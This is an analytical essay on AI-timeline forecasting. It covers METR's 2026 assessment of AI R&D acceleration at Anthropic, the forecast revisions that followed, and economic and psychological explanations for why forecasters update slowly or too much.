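On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which influenced the forecasting group's next revision more than any other source. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

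METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that most, but not all, of the team reached this conclusion.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

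The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. According to Bot Mutiny, METR considered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check and that progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

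METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated those polls as very weak evidence. Someone who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run, and many of the experiments may fail.

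Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. He defended them in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

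### The November revision

Five days later, the AI Futures forecasters brought their dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher forward to 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Lifland said his median had been about 2030. Kokotajlo's August median had been around the end of 2028. His August date of November 2027 was for a different milestone, the Automated Coder, so comparing it with his new date would understate his revision. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

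Lifland and colleagues began by estimating how much AI alone had sped up progress. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the change, one way to calculate the speed-up from AI is 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.7. They noted that the scenario in *AI 2027* reaches this level five months later. The same calculation applied to METR's range gives a speed-up from AI of 1.2 to 2.4. Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, so the report is no great surprise if the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range.

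They then used several methods to turn the speed-up into a date. A straight-line projection of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures for the share of its research done by AI gave late 2027, and extrapolating its employees' reported productivity gains gave mid-2028. The dates are fairly close, but the methods are far from independent. They rely heavily on Anthropic's recent progress and its own accounts of it, so an unusual year or a biased survey would affect several of them together.

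The earliest date came from the group's existing model. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, and the median date in those was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date became later, because the speed-up grows more slowly in those futures than in most that reach 1.7. But in August, the same model had put the chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 times at less than 4% at best. Since something so improbable seems to have happened, the model may be wrong, and the simulations they kept may predict poorly. The group looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion.

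An example shows how far such a report should move a forecaster. Suppose she expects AI to speed up progress by 1.25 times, with a standard deviation of 0.25. On a bell curve, that gives a 3.6% chance of 1.7 or more. Anthropic then announces a figure of 1.7. She thinks a company's own figure could easily be wrong by 0.5, so she gives it one-fifth of the weight and raises her estimate to 1.34. Then an outside evaluator examines the internal data and arrives at the same figure. If that halves the error she allows for, she should give the figure half the weight and raise her estimate to nearly 1.5.

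She was right to revise her forecast again, even though the number did not change between the two announcements. But she would be wrong to adopt 1.7 outright unless she had decided that her earlier view deserved almost no weight. The AI Futures forecasters may have had reason to discount their earlier view that heavily, since their model had just failed badly. A forecaster who still trusted her earlier reasoning should have revised her forecast less than they did.

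### How much the public already knew

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the report should not have surprised people so much. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems developing better AI systems), he says that anyone who made a major revision because of the report was probably right to, but must have made a mistake earlier. After the AI Futures post, he wrote that many of the revisions "feel like people fixing their failure to update previously". He asked what forecasters had expected METR to find, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their internal progress.

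He can point to several published estimates. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the technical document it published with Claude Opus 5.5. The equivalent document for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times. That figure covers acceleration from all causes, and it matches the AI Futures estimate of AI's share only by coincidence. METR raised the benchmark estimate from 1.7 to 1.9 by including newer internal models, which is a small change to have prompted such large revisions.

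Revenue had also been growing faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the leading companies' combined revenue was growing 8-fold a year in 2026, up from 4.7-fold in 2025. But combined growth can rise even if no company speeds up. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. A forecaster could therefore have considered these figures and seen nothing new in them.

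The timing also weakens the case that the AI Futures forecasters under-updated. They published their August dates on the 16th, before Anthropic released the estimates for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) had reported two days earlier that Anthropic thought AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. If the forecasters under-updated on the later figures, they did so between late September and early November, when they published no new dates. They may have started to change their minds in that period, but because they publish revisions only every few months, even a gradual change would look sudden.

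The best reply to Mowshowitz is that METR had information the public did not. The public version of Anthropic's August report put the speed-up below two. According to Brinsa, the private version put its central estimate just under two and added that a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A forecaster who relied on the public statement in August had a more reassuring account than the one inside the company.

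The unreleased models also helped distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have argued that Claude Mythos was a one-off leap and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. He doubted that argument, but he thinks only the unreleased models ruled it out. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster with a strong record, similarly said that the acceleration is visible only to someone who counts the unreleased models.

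A one-time leap and a lasting increase in pace lead to very different forecasts. Suppose a company's models normally gain 15 points a year on an index. With a single extra leap of 8 points, they would gain 23 points in the first year and 53 over three years. If the pace doubled instead, they would gain 30 points in the first year and 90 over three years.

METR's judgement about the cause of the acceleration also mattered. If AI produced most of it, each better model could help to build the next one sooner, but there would be less reason to expect this kind of feedback if the main cause was hiring. Anthropic's published benchmark figures could not settle the question, so forecasters had good reason to want an opinion from an outsider who had seen the data. This judgement gave forecasters the most reason to update, but it was also among the least certain parts of the report, because the 80%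 is a subjective estimate and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

Mowshowitz's charge is therefore fair to people who in late October still thought progress had not accelerated at all, but less fair to those who thought it had but doubted that the acceleration would last or that AI was its main cause. He says he made only minor changes because he had already made the major ones, and he worries that some people have now revised too much. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, while the AI Futures forecasters put it above 50%.

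The word "public" causes some of the confusion, because METR's conclusion was public from 5 November but most of the evidence for it was not. Forecasters who made large revisions were relying on the judgement of a few people they trusted. METR said readers had to do this more than was ideal. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic had said that week that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version, so she was also relying on her colleagues' judgement.

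### When forecasters turn together

Forecasters outside AI Futures also reversed direction. An April 2026 chart tracks people who had published at least two dates for AGI, with some indication of their uncertainty and roughly similar definitions. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their dates earlier. In 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Wildeford and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved theirs later, and Todd was the only person on the chart who moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their date moved it earlier.

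During 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus also moved to a later date, though some of that shift could be due to a change in who answered, as with AI Impacts' surveys.

The chart is rough because its maker accepted fairly loose matches between definitions, grouped the forecasts under four dates and had to guess some of the ranges. It also gives little information about people who saw the same news and didn't change their dates.

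Random changes of mind are unlikely to explain so much agreement. If eight people revised their dates independently and each was equally likely to move either way, they would all move in the same direction only one time in 128. Something probably affected them all, but it could have been random error in the evidence they shared. For example, if METR's very uncertain estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon was too high, everyone who used it would have made a similar mistake, and nobody could detect that mistake from their agreement.

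Herding probably played some part. Kokotajlo says he defers to Lifland and Greenblatt, and Cotra thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their comments on her post. The maker of the April chart treats other people's revisions as a reason to revise too. Similar revisions may therefore reflect only a few independent judgements. But herding doesn't explain why the group began revising. In August, after years of working together, the AI Futures forecasters still had medians more than two years apart for the Automated Coder. Their forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher came close together only after METR's report, as the forecasts of people with different starting points should when they all receive strong evidence.

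Over-reaction is harder to rule out. Forecasters who mistook a slow few months in 2025 for a lasting change, and then did the same with a fast few months in 2026, would have moved their dates later and then earlier, as these forecasters did. But forecasters who responded correctly would also reverse direction sometimes, because the evidence sometimes changes direction. By Nordhaus's test, the reversal at the start of 2026 is slight evidence against slow updating, and the AI Futures forecasters' three consecutive moves to earlier dates since then are equally slight evidence for it.

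A reasonable response to shared news seems the most likely explanation for the revisions in the first months of 2026, because the forecasters could point to specific results that had come sooner than they expected. The shift to later dates in 2025 is more puzzling. Amodei could see his own company's unreleased models and still moved his forecast later, so a lack of inside information can't fully explain the shift. Some of those forecasters may have been right about the evidence they had that year, before the pace of progress changed, as METR's estimate suggests it did. Alternatively, the acceleration was already visible in 2025 and most of them, including insiders, missed it.

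## Competing explanations of slow revision

A forecaster will revise her AI timelines slowly if she gives public evidence too little weight, but also if she distrusts benchmarks, has missed the latest results, or expects progress to slow down. These explanations have different implications, such as which questions she should get wrong, in which direction, and whether her errors should shrink over time.

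### From inflation to AI

The argument from economics applies to AI forecasters only if they, like economists, trust their private information too much. If they do, we would expect them to respond too little to benchmark scores and company revenue.

Overconfidence in private information doesn't by itself make a panel slow. Suppose every member starts from 2045, a public result points to 2033, and each member also has a private signal. All three are equally reliable, so each deserves a third of the weight. Overconfident members instead give their private signal two-thirds and the other two a sixth each. If the private signals also average 2033, careful members' forecasts will average 2037 and overconfident members' 2035, so overconfidence speeds the panel up. If the private signals average 2045, the averages are 2041 and 2043, so overconfidence slows it down. The argument must therefore also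 assume that AI forecasters' private information points, on average, to later dates than the public evidence does. Overconfidence can also slow a panel in later rounds, because members come to overrate their own earlier forecasts.

Nobody has measured whether AI forecasters' private information favors earlier or later dates. Cotra's lack of AI assistants suggested later dates, but the developers in METR's trial overestimated how much AI was helping them. The method economists have used requires repeated forecasts of the same quantity and a known outcome. LEAP has repeated its question on AI's importance by 2040, but the outcome isn't known yet.

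The news is also less directly related to the forecast in AI than in economics. An economist can use last quarter's inflation to forecast next quarter's, but someone who uses benchmark scores to forecast the arrival of AGI is predicting a different kind of thing from what the scores measure. The economic finding should therefore apply more readily to forecasts of next year's scores than to forecasts of dates decades away.

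Economists can check their forecasts every quarter, while AGI forecasters may wait decades. The lack of feedback might make overconfidence worse, but people may also stop revisiting a distant forecast. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) models professionals' inflation forecasts four to five years ahead. It assumes, rather than finds, that only some forecasters reconsider in any period while the rest keep their old figure. If that is right about five-year forecasts, it is at least as plausible for AGI forecasts with a date like 2050.

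Forecasters' incentives also differ. Economists may discount public news to stand out to clients, but LEAP offers its members prizes for accuracy. If this strategy causes much of the economists' bias, we have less reason to expect the same bias among LEAP members. People who publish timelines under their own names may gain more than LEAP members do from predicting an unusual date.

Findings about updating don't always carry over from one group to another. In *Minimizing Errors or Surprises?*, Pei (2025) compared 41,490 predictions by students in 18 laboratory experiments with forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The students sped up their learning only after an error larger than they had expected. The professionals did not show this pattern for most variables, and for 10 of 21 they did something close to the opposite. Pei suggests that the students used a simple rule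 because they had to make 50 forecasts in two hours. The median LEAP expert spends about eight minutes on a question, more than three times as long as the students, but probably doesn't use the computer models that most economists use.

The best support in the AI record for the argument is LEAP's late forecast of when METR's 80% time horizon will reach eight hours. The forecast suggests that the panel gave public evidence too little weight, but it doesn't show that the panel relied on private information instead.

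### A strong prior

Many past technologies took decades to change the economy, so a forecaster might reasonably give little weight to two fast years of AI progress. But someone confident enough to discount strong evidence should also give a narrow range of dates, and the LEAP experts don't. Their median dates for a 25% and a 75% chance of AGI are 2039 and 2065, which on a bell curve would mean a standard deviation of about 19 years.

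When the prior is this wide, evidence should move the date a long way. The forecaster described earlier moved two years when the evidence pointed twelve years earlier. If her prior had a standard deviation of 19 years, that small a move would be right only if the evidence had a standard deviation of more than 40 years. The calculation is rough because it treats the experts' medians as one person's beliefs and ignores the long tail of late dates. Still, it suggests that anyone with a range like the experts' who hardly revises must either distrust the evidence or underweight it.

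Enough evidence should eventually outweigh even a tight prior. If a forecaster's prior has a standard deviation of 4.5 years, one piece of evidence with a standard deviation of 10 years should get about 17% of the weight, and four independent pieces of that quality should together get about 45%.

The tournament's superforecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they can't have held a strong prior against fast change in general. Their suspicion of hype suggests that they may have held one against fast change in AI.

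Some forecasters may be confident about something other than the date of AGI, such as how slowly companies adopt new tools. Slow adoption would explain why LEAP's experts expected only modest economic growth even after very rapid AI progress. But it is a poor reason to forecast a late AGI date under LEAP's definition, which requires a system to be on sale at a reasonable price but does not require it to be widely used.

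### Impressive but not useful

A forecaster can also expect rapid progress on benchmarks but think it has little bearing on AGI. Epoch AI describes views on how much benchmark progress matters for AGI as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize. Lifland's median date for AGI was about 2031 at the time, while Erdil has argued for timelines of several decades. Erdil trusts benchmark scores less than Lifland does as a measure of progress towards machines that can do everyone's work, so his later date need not mean that he expects lower scores.

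There are good reasons for such doubt. RE-Bench is meant to measure AI's ability to do AI research, but Epoch AI points out that its tasks give quick feedback and rarely involve several things happening at once. Real research can also involve millions of lines of code. A high score therefore doesn't mean that AI can take over the research.

If scepticism about what benchmarks mean explains late AGI dates, people with late dates should forecast benchmark scores about as well as everyone else. They did in the AI Digest survey, but LEAP's members underestimated several scores. Such scepticism may explain LEAP's AGI dates, but it doesn't explain these errors, because forecasters can extrapolate a test's results even if they doubt what the test means.

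Someone who dismisses benchmark scores because only real use matters can't easily dismiss higher-than-expected AI revenue as well. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who observed that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports him, except on revenue, which was almost twice the median forecast.

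Doubts about benchmarks can turn out to be wrong. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems by December 2027, partly because he thought answering difficult questions with known answers might be much easier than having new ideas. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result holds up, the difference in difficulty was smaller than he suspected.

It is easiest to tell a sceptic from someone who under-updates when the sceptic says in advance what would change her mind. Erdil did this in 2023, when he said much better transfer learning would move his date substantially earlier. If a forecaster finds a new reason to discount each result after it appears, under-updating is a better explanation.

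### Missing the news

Some forecasters may not have seen the evidence. In *Inattentive professional forecasters*, Andrade and Le Bihan (2013) studied the European Central Bank's survey and found that its contributors often failed to update their forecasts, and disagreed even when they did update. In an earlier version, Le Bihan and Andrade (2010) estimated that about 20% of the forecasters took no notice of the new information released in a given quarter.

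Inattention on that scale can't explain much of the slow revision. If everyone were equally likely to miss a quarter, only one forecaster in 625 would miss four in a row. In Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test, a panel that takes in 80% of the news each quarter should have a b of 0.25 (0.2 ÷ 0.8). The average US forecast of nominal GDP had a b of 0.48, though in a different survey. Andrade and Le Bihan found that a model combining infrequent updates with noisy information could not match the size of the patterns in their data. Their Banque de France working paper reports that forecasters differ in how often they update, so a few may be much less attentive than the rest.

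Forecasters may have good reason to leave a forecast unchanged for a quarter. *Why Are Inflation Forecasts Sticky?* presents a model in which gathering information and announcing a new forecast are both costly, so a rational forecaster waits until the likely change is large enough to justify the cost. Forecasts of French and German inflation showed signs of such thresholds. If the members of a panel behaved this way, their combined forecast would barely move for years and then jump, much as the AI Impacts date did after ChatGPT and GPT-4.

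Inattention clearly contributed in some of the AI cases. The superforecasters seem to have missed Minerva when they made their first MATH forecasts, and the AI Digest forecast for Cybench started from an outdated score. If inattention were the main problem, though, showing forecasters the latest figure should fix it. LEAP does show its members the latest figure, and their forecasts were still too low.

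### Two mistakes about trends

Todd blames his low forecasts on two mistakes, neither of which involves private information. One was that in early 2025 he habitually forecast something between the faster trend and the older one.

Slow revision can be reasonable, at least for a while. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that time horizons double every four months or every seven, and each quarter's results for a year are twice as likely under the faster trend. Her probability for the faster trend rises from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89% and then 94%. Her forecasts that year are all too low and her revisions all go in the same direction, even though she follows Bayes' rule exactly.

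Her errors should also shrink quickly. Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved. LEAP's forecasts in spring 2026 are harder to explain this way, because they still matched the seven-month trend about two years after the faster trend began. Either the panel thought the evidence from those two years was very weak, or it had given that evidence too little weight.

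Todd also made the mistake of treating percentage scores as if they rose in a straight line. When scores are low, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, because both double the number of problems solved. Scores can't keep doubling as they approach 100%, so they tend to follow an S-shaped curve on which the odds of solving a problem grow by a steady factor. If the odds grow fourfold each year, a score of 2% becomes 8%, 25%, 57% and then 84%. A forecaster who adds last year's gain would predict 13% for the year the score reaches 25%, which is far too low, and 89% for the year it reaches 84%, which is slightly too high.

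This fits the AI Digest results fairly well. The median forecast was too low for OSWorld and Cybench, which started at 25% and 35%, and too high for SWE-bench Verified, which started at 55% or more. But Epoch AI reports that some forecasters overestimated SWE-bench Verified because they expected its score to climb quickly through the steep part of the S-shaped curve.

The LEAP panel's forecasts look more like straight lines. Its median expert expected FrontierMath scores to rise by about ten percentage points a year from 19%. People can make a similar mistake with time horizons, even though these aren't percentages. The median superforecaster expected the 80% horizon to grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.5 hours by the end of the year. If the horizon kept adding hours at that rate, instead of doubling at a steady rate, it would reach eight hours in the summer of 2028, the same year the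 superforecasters gave. The same calculation for the experts gives autumn 2028, two years before their median answer, so they must have expected progress to slow for some other reason as well.

### When small revisions are a good sign

Small revisions don't by themselves suggest a bad forecaster. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) examined the geopolitical tournament in which Philip Tetlock's research group identified the first superforecasters. The study covered 515 people who worked alone on 481 questions between 2011 and 2015. The median question was open for 81 days. On average, people made two forecasts per question and changed their probability by 20 percentage points at each revision.

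The most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts. Atanasov and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2. Always answering 50% scores 0.5. An untrained forecaster with average habits would score 0.36, while one who either revised by 10 points at a time instead of 20 or revised somewhat more often than average would score 0.33. People who often re-entered the same forecast did slightly worse. After becoming superforecasters and joining teams, people averaged about five forecasts per question and revised by 11 points at a time.

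The revisions were small mostly because the first forecasts were good, and people who start close to the right answer have less need to move. When the researchers recalculated everyone's last forecast with all revisions 30% smaller, accuracy fell by up to 4%. Revisions 20% to 30% larger improved it by only 0.3%. So these forecasters seem to have under-reacted slightly, although in a separate test based on Augenblick and Rabin's measure of movement, their forecasts moved too much on average.

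Evidence about AI often arrives in a few large pieces, such as the release of a new model. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply where large shifts are common, such as in drug trials, where the public learns the results in a few highly informative steps. A forecaster who starts far from the truth also needs to make large revisions, as the superforecasters did after Minerva.

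Small revisions also have to be frequent to keep up with the evidence. If two years of news justify moving a date eight years earlier, a forecaster can get there by moving it four months earlier every month. If she answers a survey only once a year and moves the date four months each time, she will have moved it only eight months in those two years.

### Strong news and weak news

Augenblick and colleagues tested how people react to news of different strengths. In their main experiment, a computer chose one of two decks of cards with equal probability. 500 people saw a card from the chosen deck and estimated the chance that it came from each deck. The researchers used 16 strengths of evidence, so the correct probability for the likelier deck ranged from just over 50% to about 95%.

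People over-reacted when the correct answer was below about 64% and under-reacted when it was above that. The researchers summarise the pattern with a formula:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength) to the power 0.76

Strength here is the natural logarithm of the odds. By this formula, a card that should move someone to 51% moves her to about 52%, roughly twice as far as it should. A card that should move her to 95% moves her only to 88%.

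The same news can therefore lead a forecaster to over-update or under-update, depending on how often she considers it. Suppose ten pieces of news arrive over a year, each strong enough to move her from 50% to 55%. Together they should move her from 50% to 88%. Under the formula, she reaches 93% if she updates on each piece as it arrives, but only 82% if she ignores them all until December and then treats them as one strong signal. Her estimate might be even lower, because people in the experiment gave three cards shown together less weight than a single card that should have had the same effect.

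The experiment gives one reason why someone who follows AI news every day might update too much while a panelist who answers occasionally updates too little. But the AI Digest respondents who had seen o3's results raised their FrontierMath forecasts too far after a single strong piece of news, which is the opposite of what the experiment suggests.

The same researchers found a similar pattern in betting on more than 20,000 sports events and in the prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. Option prices moved too much when expiry was far off, and too little or about the right amount within about two weeks of expiry. Most pieces of news about a distant event are weak, so this pattern would make forecasts of AGI dates move too much rather than too little. It better explains why forecasters under-react on benchmark questions that are about to resolve.

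### Which side is the cautious one?

People who keep predicting late dates for transformative AI often see themselves as cautious. In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Schubert (2026) argues that caution no longer supports late dates. By caution he means preferring solid evidence, such as clear trends, to hunches and long chains of theory. Cotra's Bio Anchors report, a leading attempt in 2020 to date transformative AI, compared the computing power used to train AI with estimates of the computing power of the human brain. Its median date was around 2052, but the comparison was debatable and changing other assumptions moved the date by decades, so a cautious reader could reasonably set the report aside.

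Forecasters now have direct measurements of what AI can do and can see how much people pay for it. Schubert considers revenue the stronger evidence because it requires less theory. He accepts that growth could slow, but very long timelines require it to slow dramatically. He thinks people who expect that should have to show why.

Schubert also gives less weight to surveys of economists. Those surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected annual growth of only 3.5% by 2050, even in its scenario of rapid AI progress. He suspects they had not thought much about how AI affects growth. Kevin Kuruc replied that the institute appears to have chosen economists who study that. Kuruc added that growth without AI might be about 1.75%, so the economists could be expecting AI to double it.

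Another reader, Yarrow Bouchard, objected that a trend can't be used to predict the future unless someone can explain its cause. A car's speed rises when the driver presses the accelerator, but nobody concludes that it will pass the speed of light. This demand is fair, and some forecasters have tried to meet it. In March 2025 Todd named four causes of AI progress: initial training on large amounts of data, further training by trial and error, more computing time for each answer, and software that lets models act as agents. He predicted that all four would continue to drive progress through 2028, and he reports that so far they have. Someone who expects a slowdown should explain which of these causes will stop driving progress.

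Craig Green's reply is harder to answer. He thinks current AI could add a great deal to the economy once companies have enough computing power and have learned to use AI well, even if technical problems stop anyone from building AGI. Revenue would then keep growing even though AGI was no closer.

Another commenter quoted a rule drawn from fast-growing software companies that annual growth falls by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. As a rough projection, suppose OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was growing fourfold a year when it reached $105 billion in August 2026, and then slowed according to that rule. It would still reach $840 billion between mid-2028 and early 2029. Schubert would then be right, without any extreme assumptions, that AI had become a large industry, and Green could still be right that AGI was not close. A late date for AGI therefore remains defensible,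 but someone who holds it can't just call the alternative speculative and needs to point to a particular obstacle.

### The explanations compared

The explanations can overlap, and one forecaster may have several reasons for moving slowly.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Cases that fit | Cases that conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much trust in private information | Weak response to public news, and wide disagreement among people who have seen it | Economists' neglect of the consensus; LEAP members who moved in opposite directions on AI's importance | Superforecasters' large revisions after Minerva; similar forecasts from LEAP's industry staff and other experts |
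| Strong prior | Small revisions and narrow ranges | Superforecasters' suspicion of hype in 2022 | LEAP experts' wide range of AGI dates; overestimates of climate technology |
| Doubt about benchmarks | Accurate scores with late dates, and larger revisions when AI proves useful | AI Digest respondents with later dates | LEAP's low benchmark forecasts |
| Missing the news | Errors that shrink once people see current figures | First MATH forecasts in the 2022 tournament; Cybench | LEAP, which shows current figures |
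| Expecting the fast trend to fade | Forecasts between two trends, with errors that shrink within a year or so | Todd's forecasts in 2025 | LEAP's time-horizon forecast in 2026 |
| Reading growth as a straight line | Forecasts too low at low scores and slightly too high near the top | LEAP on FrontierMath; superforecasters on the eight-hour horizon; the pattern of AI Digest errors | SWE-bench Verified, where some cited the S-shaped curve and still overshot |
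| Under-reaction to strong news | Too little movement after major results, too much after minor ones | LEAP's short-range benchmark forecasts | AI Digest's over-reaction to o3 |
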